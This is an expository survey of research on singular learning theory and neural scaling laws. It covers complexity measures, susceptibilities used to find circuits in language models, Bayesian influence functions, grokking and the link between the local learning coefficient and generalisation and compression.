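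For example, suppose a learner must memorise one label for each word, and a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank². After n examples, the learner has seen most words with ranks below about √n. The rarer words make up roughly 1/√n of the text, so the error falls as n^(−½). The number of labels learned and the capacity computed from the error both grow as √n. The capacity keeps growing because there are always more labels to learn, even though each one is simple.

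Fitted scaling laws also conflict with classical statistics on the effect of model size. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) points out that standard bounds include a variance term that grows with the number of parameters, but the fitted laws have no such term. Singular learning theory can explain part of this conflict, because extra parameters may barely change λ, but it does not by itself explain an exponent below 1.

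Power laws do not require gradient descent either. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) derives them for an ideal Bayesian learner. A wide network generates the data, and the importance of its features falls off as a power law. How fast the error falls depends on which features the learner can recover from n examples.

### How complex data produce a power law

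Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, derive the exponent from a property of the data: the number of parameters, T(ε), in the smallest network whose error rate is within ε of the lowest possible. They call this network the teacher. As ε shrinks, T(ε) grows slowly for easy data and quickly for complex data.

The argument starts with a result by Buzaglo and colleagues about networks drawn at random. Suppose every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and each unit has an extra weight that scales its output. A large random network computes the same function as a given teacher if it matches the teacher's parameters and the scaling weights of all its surplus units are zero, whatever the weights going into those units. The probability of a match is at least about Q^(−m), where m is the number of teacher parameters plus the number of units in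 the large network.

If the teacher makes no errors, a PAC-Bayes argument limits the error of a random network that fits all n training examples to (m log Q + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is another 1/n law, with m log Q in the role of λ. Real data seldom allow a perfect small teacher, so Dziugaite and Roy replace the perfectly fitting networks with draws from a Gibbs posterior. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound on the error is then the smallest value, over all ε, of

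ε + √(ε·T(ε)/n).

A larger teacher reduces the first term but can increase the second. If T(ε) grows as ε^(−p), the two terms balance when ε is n^(−1/(p+1)), so the error falls at least that fast. For p = 9, the bound falls as n^(−0.1), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. If T(ε) grows only as a power of log(1/ε), the bound falls roughly as 1/n.

At the balance point, the teacher's size grows as n^(p/(p+1)). Under a power law with exponent 1/(p+1), the learning capacity grows at the same rate. A growing capacity can therefore mean that larger samples allow the learner to use more complex solutions.

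Singular learning theory gives almost the same exponent if we assume that solutions with excess loss ε have learning coefficients λ proportional to ε^(−p). The local free energy is then nε plus a constant times ε^(−p) log n, which is lowest when ε is proportional to (log n/n)^(1/(p+1)). Each solution's λ is constant, but as n grows the learner moves to solutions with larger λ. The assumption is about which solutions are available at every level of accuracy, and it does not follow from Watanabe's theorem.

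Dziugaite and Roy also use the theorem in reverse. If error falls only as n^(−0.3), that is evidence that T(ε) grows at least about as fast as ε^(−2.33), since slower growth would guarantee faster learning. The inference is strict only for draws from the Gibbs posterior. If a network trained by gradient descent learns slowly, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the data.

The bounds are still loose. In a small test on MNIST, a teacher with three hidden units and 3,167 parameters had an error of 14.5%, which gave a bound of 37.4%. This bound assumes the teacher's weights could be rounded to 16 values without increasing its error, which Dziugaite and Roy had not tried. The theory also works best when the student network is no larger than the teacher, which leaves out the most overparameterised networks.

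### Leaving out the early examples

A learner's performance on its first few examples may be a poor guide to how well it will predict after training. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) shows how this affects model selection. The marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy, weights the loss on the first example as heavily as the loss on the last.

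Suppose model A has a very broad prior but learns quickly, while model B starts with better guesses and ends slightly worse:

| Loss (nats) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per example, first 20 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Per example, next 980 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Total for 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,040 |
| Total without the first 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The marginal likelihood favours B by 40 nats, although A has predicted better since the 21st example. A would need about 3,000 examples after the first 20 to make up for its poor start.

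The conditional marginal likelihood scores only the later examples, given the earlier ones. Its negative logarithm is F_n − F_m, where m is the number of earlier examples. For large samples, this is about (n − m)L0 + λ log(n/m). The constant that depends on the prior cancels, but L0 remains, so the score depends on how well the model predicts as well as on its complexity. Unlike the full marginal likelihood, it also depends on which examples come first.

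Lotfi and colleagues found that the marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with the test performance of trained neural architectures, and that using it to set hyperparameters could lead to both underfitting and overfitting. The conditional marginal likelihood was more closely related to generalisation across a range of data set sizes. It worked particularly well for setting the hyperparameters of deep kernel models, which combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. They also argued that models which train faster do not necessarily have a higher marginal likelihood, contrary to an earlier claim.

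They call the conditional version only a partial remedy, and they don't think including the early terms is always a mistake. Scientists testing fixed hypotheses want to judge the prior predictions. General relativity allowed few possible orbits for Mercury, and the observed orbit was one of them, so the data support it over rivals that could have accommodated many others. But someone choosing a network to deploy wants to know how well it will predict after training, and the early losses can mislead them about that.

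### Information in the area under a loss curve

Some researchers use the early losses, rather than leaving them out, to measure how much a network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) defines epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit, the definition selects the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the length of this program, and the expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

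Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into the weights. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. During a single pass through the data, they record the loss on each example before the network trains on it, subtract the final network's loss on the same example, and add up the differences.

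For a Bayesian learner, this area would be the loss in foresight minus the loss in hindsight, which is the KL divergence from the posterior to the original prior. The area is also closely related to the learning capacity C. If the excess loss follows A·n^(−a) with a below 1, the area is about C/(1 − a), or 1.43 times the capacity for a = 0.3. If the excess loss follows λ/n, the capacity stays at λ while the area grows as λ log n. However, a loss curve from one training run is not quite a learning curve, since the early loss may be high because the network has taken too few training steps rather than because it has seen too few examples.

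Finzi and colleagues say that the estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit on a code length from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit on anything. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the resulting program would run within the time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergences between their predictions, but it is usually two to ten times slower. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods often rank data sets similarly.

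One test used cellular automata, rows of cells that each switch on or off according to their neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly and then stopped, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss was small. The area was also small under rule 30, which gives patterns that look random, because the loss hardly fell. Only rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, gave a long, slow decline and a large area. The total loss would have ranked rule 30 highest, although the models learned almost nothing from it.

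Epiplexity measures the data, relative to a computing budget. The estimate comes from a network's weights, but Finzi and colleagues choose the network's size and training settings to give the shortest total description of each data set. They contrast this with model selection, which holds the data fixed and compares models. Reordering the same records can change the value. Chess games had a higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, probably because working backwards requires a better understanding of the board. The difference disappeared when the computing budget was small.

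## What does a network's response to particular data reveal?

We can also change the mix of training data, instead of adding more of the same kind, and measure how the posterior around the network's trained weights shifts. A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of a chosen quantity changes as the mix changes. Researchers have used susceptibilities to find the parts of a language model that handle particular patterns in text, and to choose training data that strengthen or suppress those parts.

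### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with examples from another distribution, such as computer code. The population loss of weights w becomes

L_h(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w),

where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new distribution minus the loss on the old one. The local posterior gives w a probability proportional to e^(−nβL_h(w)) times a prior centred on the trained weights.

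Let φ(w) be the quantity whose average we want to follow. Raising h from zero multiplies the weight of each w by about 1 − nβh·ΔL(w), which subtracts nβh times the average of φ·ΔL. The probabilities must still add up to one, and rescaling them adds back nβh times the average of φ times the average of ΔL. The average of φ therefore changes at the rate −nβ·Cov(φ, ΔL). Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

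χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance is taken over the posterior for the original data, so one set of Langevin samples around the trained network is enough to predict its response to many shifts.

ΔL is the average of ℓ_x(w) − L(w) over examples x from the new distribution, where ℓ_x is the loss on one example. Since covariance is linear, χ is the average of the per-example susceptibilities

χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L).

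Over the training distribution these average zero, because replacing some of the data with more of the same changes nothing.

*Structural Inference* checked the averaging rule on a small language model by estimating each response both directly, with 10% of the data replaced, and by averaging over individual tokens (words or pieces of words). The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.958. The averages should be ten times the direct estimates, and the fitted slope was 9.8.

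### Two patterns and one component

Suppose 75% of examples follow pattern A and 25% follow pattern B. One component of the network has a single weight. We move that weight a distance v from its trained value and keep all other weights fixed. This raises the loss on an A example by 2v² and lowers the loss on a B example by 2v², so the population loss rises by v². The component helps with A and hinders B.

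Let φ be this rise, v², and let nβ be 50, with no pull towards the trained weights. The posterior for v is then normal with variance 0.01, and the variance of v² is 0.0002.

| Pattern | Change in its loss | Change relative to population loss | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2v² | v² | −0.0002 |
| B | −2v² | −3v² | +0.0006 |

The susceptibilities cancel when weighted by 75% and 25%. They average +0.0002 for an equal mixture of A and B. If this mixture replaces 10% of the training data, the formula predicts that the average of φ will rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.0002, from 0.0100 to 0.0110. The exact value is 0.0111.

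*Structural Inference* interprets a negative value as the component "expressing" a pattern and a positive value as the component "suppressing" it. That reading works for A and B, but the values are measured relative to the average example. If the loss on a rare third pattern rises by 0.5v², moving the weight harms these examples too, yet their susceptibility is +0.0001. A positive value may therefore mean only that the component helps a pattern less than it helps most others. *Structural Inference* subtracts each component's mean before interpreting the signs, but this does not remove the ambiguity.

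### Recovering known circuits in a language model

Their language model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. For each head, φ was the rise in population loss when only that head's weights varied. The researchers measured its response to 20,000 tokens from each source, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation.

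The first combination accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike, mainly distinguishing the ends of words from spaces and the starts of words. Some of this uniformity may come from the estimator, which subtracts a product of two averages, one calculated while only the head varies and the other while all the weights vary. The second average is the same for every head, so it adds a shared term to their responses.

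The second combination accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it picked out the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has already appeared in a patent and the text reaches "Prior" again, the circuit predicts "Art". Earlier work had identified five heads in this circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. In the second combination, all five had positive signs and the other eleven heads had negative signs. A random division of a layer's eight heads into two groups would match the known division about once in 127 attempts, and both layers matched. The result held in all four networks trained from different random starts. A third combination partly matched heads that earlier work had linked to closing brackets.

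This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about the circuit, but weaker evidence that they would reveal an unknown circuit. The researchers knew which heads to look for, and the combination in which they looked explained less than 2% of the variance.

In the plotted cases, susceptibilities had a negligible correlation with the results of ablation, which switches off a head and records the change in loss. Susceptibilities therefore provide information that ablation does not. They also depend on context. One head's responses to the token "to" formed two separate groups, positive when the token was an ordinary English word and negative when it was part of a LaTeX command.

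### Hundreds of clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 sources and, for each token, recorded one susceptibility per attention head. After removing the response common to all heads, they linked each token to those with the most similar responses and found 510 groups with few links to tokens outside the group.

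The clustering sometimes separates different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics. It also sometimes groups different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

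Their explanation starts from a table of the true probability of every next token in every context. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, which are patterns linking groups of contexts to groups of continuations. Because susceptibilities are linear in the change to the data, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can compute the modes of real text because the true probabilities are unknown, so the clusters support the explanation only indirectly.

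As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many components that are rarely active. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, which may have affected the match rate.

Gordon and colleagues also tested the clusters in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in every model the clusters remained better separated than random groups of tokens. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that this is because sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and because responses to more modes may blur the clusters together. The lower count therefore may not mean that the larger models are simpler.

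### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will alter a network, we can try to work backwards from a desired alteration to the data that would cause it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each possible change in the data. Leaving out the factor nβ, a small change dh in the data shifts the measured averages by dμ = χ·dh. For a desired shift dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is

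dh = χ†·dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, a form of inverse that exists for any matrix. Where the network responds weakly, the formula calls for a large change in the data, which is also where a linear approximation is least reliable.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They scored training tokens on the second combination of heads and multiplied the loss on tokens strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four networks with each multiplier, then used a standard test of whether heads attend to earlier repetitions. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 4, they formed earlier and more strongly than normal, and networks often had three induction heads, while ordinary networks typically had one.

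The intervention suppressed induction, but this is unsurprising because training ignored the tokens that show the pattern. A simple search for repeated sequences might have selected many of the same tokens. Suppressing induction also changed the network's responses to some other patterns, including numbers and word endings.

The second experiment was harder because the network could learn either of two rules. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two numbers were equal. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it has learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

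When two solutions fit equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. Measurements on 30 trained networks suggested two kinds. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the researchers expected them to make the nesting solution more complex. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and were expected to make the counting solution more complex. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the added examples do not directly show which rule is right.

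They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both changes went in the intended direction, but only one worked as predicted. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left the counting solution's nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" strings lowered both LLCs, the nesting solution's more than the counting solution's. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear formula.

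Another possible reason is that the susceptibilities follow the loss on the original data, while the LLC on new data depends on the loss on the new data. In the two-pattern example, the component's estimated LLC is nβ times the average rise in loss, or 50 × 0.01 = ½. After the 10% shift, the population loss rises by only 0.9v², but v² now averages 0.0111, so the average rise is still 0.01. The LLC is therefore still ½, although the susceptibility is +0.0002. A susceptibility of this kind leaves out part of the change in the LLC, so even its sign can be misleading.

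### Predicting which physical data will help

In physics, the data often have a natural parameter to vary. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability h. They kept only grids that percolate, meaning a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The training data covered h from 0.35 to 0.6, and the network predicted the sites one at a time, starting with the bottom row.

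The researchers measured how the average loss at each value of h responded to a small change in h. This susceptibility was negative below about 0.475 and positive above it, and it shrank towards zero during training. Since 0.475 is the average h in the training data, they concluded that the network first fitted the middle of the range and then became accurate across all of it. We can learn little about percolation from this result, because whether a path exists doesn't depend on whether most sites are occupied.

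They therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites. A site is critical if, given the network's input so far, no path can reach the top unless that site is occupied. This part of the susceptibility was positive throughout and largest at small h. The researchers took this to mean that sparse grids make it easier to improve at predicting percolation.

To test the prediction, they retrained the network on data weighted towards small or large h. They gave each network the bottom eight rows of each of 16,384 grids, had it generate the top eight, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained mostly on sparse grids learned to complete the path sooner, and those trained mostly on dense grids learned to do so later.

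The prediction was correct, but a measure that takes less compute gave nearly the same result. The researchers also calculated, to first order, how much a training step on grids with a given h would reduce the loss at critical sites. This measure ranked the values of h consistently too, although it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. The loss itself did not rank them consistently. Counting critical sites might also have suggested sparse grids, since they have fewer alternative routes to the top.

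In a second experiment, a smaller transformer predicted the motion of 64 particles falling and colliding in a box. The experiment had no natural parameter to vary, so the researchers created one by giving more weight to states with a larger total collision force. The susceptibility of the attention heads changed from positive to negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so measuring it alone would have missed the change.

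### The influence of one example on another

The measured quantity φ can also be the loss on a single example. The response then shows how giving one training example more weight would change the prediction of another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define this influence as

−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i is the loss on the training example and ℓ_j is the loss on the other one.

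After the coin lands heads in 700 of 1,000 tosses, one head has an influence of −0.00043 on another head and +0.0010 on a tail. Doubling the weight of one head therefore makes the learner slightly better at predicting heads and slightly worse at predicting tails.

The classical influence function gives the same values for this coin, but it requires the inverse of the Hessian, so it fails for the two-weight version, whose Hessian has no inverse. Practitioners usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. Kreer and colleagues show that this corresponds, to first order, to the pull towards the trained weights in the local posterior. Their version of the influence function also includes higher-order effects of the loss, which the Hessian does not capture.

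For large networks, the main alternative to the Bayesian influence function is EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with smaller matrices. The computation needed to set up EK-FAC grows with the cube of a layer's width, and it covers only linear and convolutional layers. The Bayesian influence function needs no such set-up and works with any differentiable network, but it must evaluate every example at every sampled set of weights. It is most useful for language models, where one set of samples gives the influence of every token on every other.

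In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest links joined tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". In an image classifier, the method and EK-FAC often ranked similar or identical training images as most influential. A more demanding test is to retrain the network on altered data and check whether the influence scores predict the result. Kreer and colleagues report that their method matched the best classical methods on this test and often did better than other strong ones.

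They also identify a weakness that affects every experiment with local susceptibilities. The definition of the local posterior includes the inverse temperature and the strength of the pull, and there is no theory for choosing either one. Their results in tests against retraining were stable over a wide range of settings, but Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically check whether theirs were.

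### Does any of this measure complexity?

A single susceptibility does not measure a network's complexity. It can be positive or negative, and it averages zero over the training data for simple and complex networks alike. Its size also depends on how far apart the original and shifted data distributions are. Halving the shift halves the susceptibility, even though the network is the same. *Structural Inference* advises against reading much into differences in magnitude between shifts.

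We can get a measure of complexity from how much each training example influences its own loss. This influence is −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_i), or minus the variance of the example's loss across the posterior. For ordinary Bayesian inference, half the sum of these variances over the training set is, on average, the singular fluctuation ν.

The variance of the total loss, which measures the response to temperature, differs from that sum by the total of the influences between different examples. For the coin, the covariances between different tosses add up to −½, so the sum is 1 but the variance of the total loss is ½.

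For most of their examples and images, Kreer and colleagues divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which turns it into a correlation. This stops a few very sensitive examples from dominating the comparison. It also makes every example's influence on itself exactly −1, which removes the variances needed to calculate ν.

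## Do these measures predict how networks trained by gradient descent generalise?

Singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner with a fixed model behaves, on average, as it receives more and more data. Gradient descent produces a single set of weights from one random start and one finite data set. No general theorem connects the two, so researchers have had to test by experiment whether the measures predict generalisation.

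Three claims about these measures are easy to confuse: that they track the changes training makes in a network, that they rank networks by test loss, and that they put an upper limit on a network's error. The local learning coefficient (LLC) has tracked these changes well. There is much less evidence that it ranks networks by test loss, and an LLC estimate does not give an upper limit on any network's error.

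### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

If training drew weights from a Bayesian posterior, the chance of ending in a region would depend only on its loss and on how much of the prior it contains. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the idea that training behaves this way the strong volume hypothesis. If it holds, an architecture would favour good generalisation just by giving simple functions more volume in parameter space.

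They cite two findings that support this. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found networks with low training loss. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised much like networks trained by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues found evidence that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is approximately a Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

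Scherlis and Belrose still think the strong hypothesis is probably false for real networks. Langevin sampling draws from the posterior only after an unrealistically long time. SGD has an additional problem, even in a loss with just two directions, one steep (curvature 1) and one shallow (curvature 0.1). In a Bayesian posterior, a direction's variance is inversely proportional to its curvature, so the shallow direction has ten times the variance of the steep one. Gradient descent without noise multiplies a displacement by e^(−ht) over time t, where h is the curvature. If both directions start with variance 1, at t = 5 the shallow direction has about 8,000 times the variance of the steep one.

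Adding equal noise in all directions would eventually restore the correct ratio of ten. But the noise in SGD comes from its random batches and is stronger in steeper directions. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, the weights end up with the same variance in both directions, so their spread no longer reflects the shape of the loss.

Scherlis and Belrose prefer the weaker hypothesis that the probability of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the share of the prior that region contains. This hypothesis makes no assumption about how the weights are distributed within a region. If true, it would justify comparing solutions by their volume, but it remains a conjecture.

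Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the theory describes how a posterior changes as the sample size n grows, while n stays fixed during training. In a toy network, Chen and colleagues found that the loss fell and the LLC rose both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when SGD took more steps on the same data. Urdshals and colleagues describe this experiment and note that mature theory explains the Bayesian case, but the resemblance to SGD is only an empirical finding.

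### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues looked for a link between the LLC and test accuracy in ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They changed one training setting at a time and trained with five random seeds for each value:

| Setting varied | Values tried | Training steps | What went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5, from 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | A higher rate |
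| Batch size | 7, from 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | Smaller batches |
| Momentum | 10, from 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | More momentum |

The table covers 22 settings and 110 runs. Repeating the first two series with momentum gave very similar results. In another 12 settings, a stronger penalty on large weights was also associated with a lower LLC. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish the networks, but the LLC estimates did.

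The pattern is consistent, but it is a correlation. The learning rate the researchers chose could have affected the LLC and the test accuracy in separate ways. A stricter test would hold every setting fixed and check whether the seeds with lower LLCs also had higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues plot averages over seeds, so readers can't make this comparison from their plots.

Changing the batch size also changed the number of passes through the training data. All the runs in the batch size series took 100,000 steps, so networks trained with batches of 16 went through the 50,000 training images 32 times, while those trained with batches of 1,024 went through them 2,048 times. The differences between the networks could reflect the number of passes as well as the noise from small batches.

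A higher learning rate could also lower LLC estimates even if the true coefficient stayed the same. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because its steps overshoot. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.2 lowers this limit from 400 to 10, and LLC estimates from short chains depend partly on curvature. Nobody knows the true coefficient of ResNet18, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the coefficient fell or only the estimate did.

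### Grokking

The contrast between solutions is sharper in grokking, where a network learns its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly if training continues. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number such as 97. The network can fit the training pairs by memorising them or by learning the rule.

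Suppose the memorising solution has an LLC of 300, the rule has an LLC of 200, and both fit 3,000 training examples equally well. Their free energies differ by 100 × log 3,000, or about 800 nats, so a Bayesian learner would almost certainly choose the rule. SGD can remain at the memorising solution for thousands of steps, and the free energy does not predict when it will leave. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to explain which solution is preferable, and attribute the timing to training dynamics.

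They derive formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For a typical solution with K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, as long as K is not too large,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

With 100 hidden units and addition modulo 97, d is 194 and p is 97, so λ is 14,500, only 50 less than half the parameter count (14,550). Each hidden unit accounts for ½ of that difference, because doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged. A much lower λ requires a solution that uses fewer distinct units. With 20 distinct units, the formula gives 2,900 if the surplus units contribute nothing to λ. Kurumadani's bounds for other activation functions suggest that surplus units usually do contribute.

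Cullen and colleagues also estimated LLCs during training. The estimates followed the onset of generalisation and correlated with how severe the grokking was under different training settings. This supports their account of a move from a high-LLC solution to a low-LLC one.

But the low LLC cannot by itself explain the better test performance. Complexity adds only λ/n to a Bayesian learner's expected loss, so with 3,000 training pairs, reducing λ from 300 to 200 lowers that loss by 0.03 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.57 nats. The memorising network fails because its population loss is high. The theory also assumes that the weights are near a minimum of the population loss, and the memorising network's weights need not be. To connect a low LLC on the training data with good predictions, we must also assume that solutions which constrain the weights less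 are more likely to have captured the rule. That seems true of modular addition, but it is not part of Watanabe's theorem.

The optimiser can matter more than the posterior. In one experiment in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks learned addition modulo 127 from 3,225 of the 16,129 possible pairs. The optimiser, Adam, adapts the step size for each weight. It found solutions that generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but not at 0.005. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so no quantity computed from the model, prior and data alone could have predicted the difference. Lau and colleagues saw the opposite trend in ResNet18, where higher learning rates went with better generalisation.

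An LLC measured at the final weights might still have distinguished the two kinds of solution. Measuring a network after training is a weaker test of the theory than predicting where training will end, but it could be just as useful in practice.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found that complexity also falls by a very different measure. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, rounded its weights to four levels and cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks. Each distinct block has a complexity score based on how often small, randomly chosen computer programs produce it. A block that occurs eight times adds its score only once, plus log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so repeated blocks add little to the total. The total stayed high while the network memorised, fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at step 100,000.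 By then, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy.

They set the four levels separately for each layer according to the distribution of its weights, so shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor would not lower the total. But weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, could still have contributed by shrinking some rows and columns more than others. That would produce the kind of banded pattern they observed. The generalising network had more regular weights, but we can't infer from this whether its learning coefficient was lower.

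### How far can a language model be compressed?

A low learning coefficient means that many nearby weights work almost as well, so a network should tolerate having its weights stored less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues make this precise for a code in which the sender chooses a distribution from a finite list, transmits its position on the list, and then transmits the data encoded with that distribution. The position takes fewer bits to send if the distribution occupies more of parameter space. If the model contains the true distribution, the excess over the ideal message length has the same log n and log log n terms as Watanabe's free energy formula.

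The link to practical compression is less rigorous. Suppose we round each of d weights to a grid and allow the loss to rise by ε. Comparing the volume of one grid cell with the volume of good weights suggests that each weight needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. This ignores the shape of the region. A long, thin region can have a larger volume than a grid cell and still fail to contain it.

To test the link, the researchers took checkpoints from nine Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found the fewest levels per weight that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates generally needed more levels. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted with some checkpoints left out accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

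The 0.98 agreement is less impressive than it looks, because in most of these models the LLC estimate rose steadily with the training step, and plotting the required number of levels against the step gave a similar curve. Any quantity that grew smoothly during training could have fitted well. A better test would compare networks trained for equally long but with different LLCs.

The theory doesn't predict the number of levels either. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives no more than half a bit per weight when ε is 0.5, but even a grid with two levels takes one bit. The constants the formula leaves out must account for most of the storage.

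LLC estimation and rounding are also similar procedures, because both change the weights and measure how much worse the network performs. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds and used an effective sample size of 30. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 nats per token, which is a very large increase for a language model. The experiment gives good evidence that networks sensitive to one kind of weight change are sensitive to the other, but weaker evidence that either sensitivity measures the exponent λ.

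Other forms of compression gave mixed results:

| Change to the weights | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of levels chosen to minimise the loss | Close to linear over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Rising, with worse linear fits |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
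| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| The same amount of noise for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

The constant noise may have failed as a test because the size of the weights changed during training. The same noise would then disturb some checkpoints much more than others.

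### Measuring volume instead of an exponent

Scherlis and Belrose measure how much of parameter space a solution occupies, not how quickly that volume shrinks. They define a region by moving in a straight line from the trained weights in every direction until the network's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialisation distribution fall inside this region. Like Ji and colleagues' estimator, the measure compares predictions instead of losses, so the network does not have to be at a minimum of the loss.

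At realistic tolerances, ranking networks by volume can give a different order from ranking them by exponent. Suppose network A has a volume of e^(−50)·ε^10 at tolerance ε, and network B has a volume of ε^12. A has the lower exponent, but at ε = 0.01, B's volume is larger by a factor of about e^41, so specifying B takes about 41 fewer nats. A becomes the simpler network only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹.

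To estimate the volume, the researchers choose random directions, find the distance r to the boundary in each, and average r^N, where N is the number of weights. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction with a 1% larger r contributes about 10^14,700 times as much to the average. The directions with the largest r are rare, so almost every sample misses them, and the estimate is nearly always far too small. The researchers reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training.

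The estimated probability for Pythia-31M was one in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. Storing a weight at ordinary precision takes only 32 bits. Part of the excess probably comes from underestimating the volume, and part may come from the initialisation distribution, which assigns very little probability to weights that have moved far during training.

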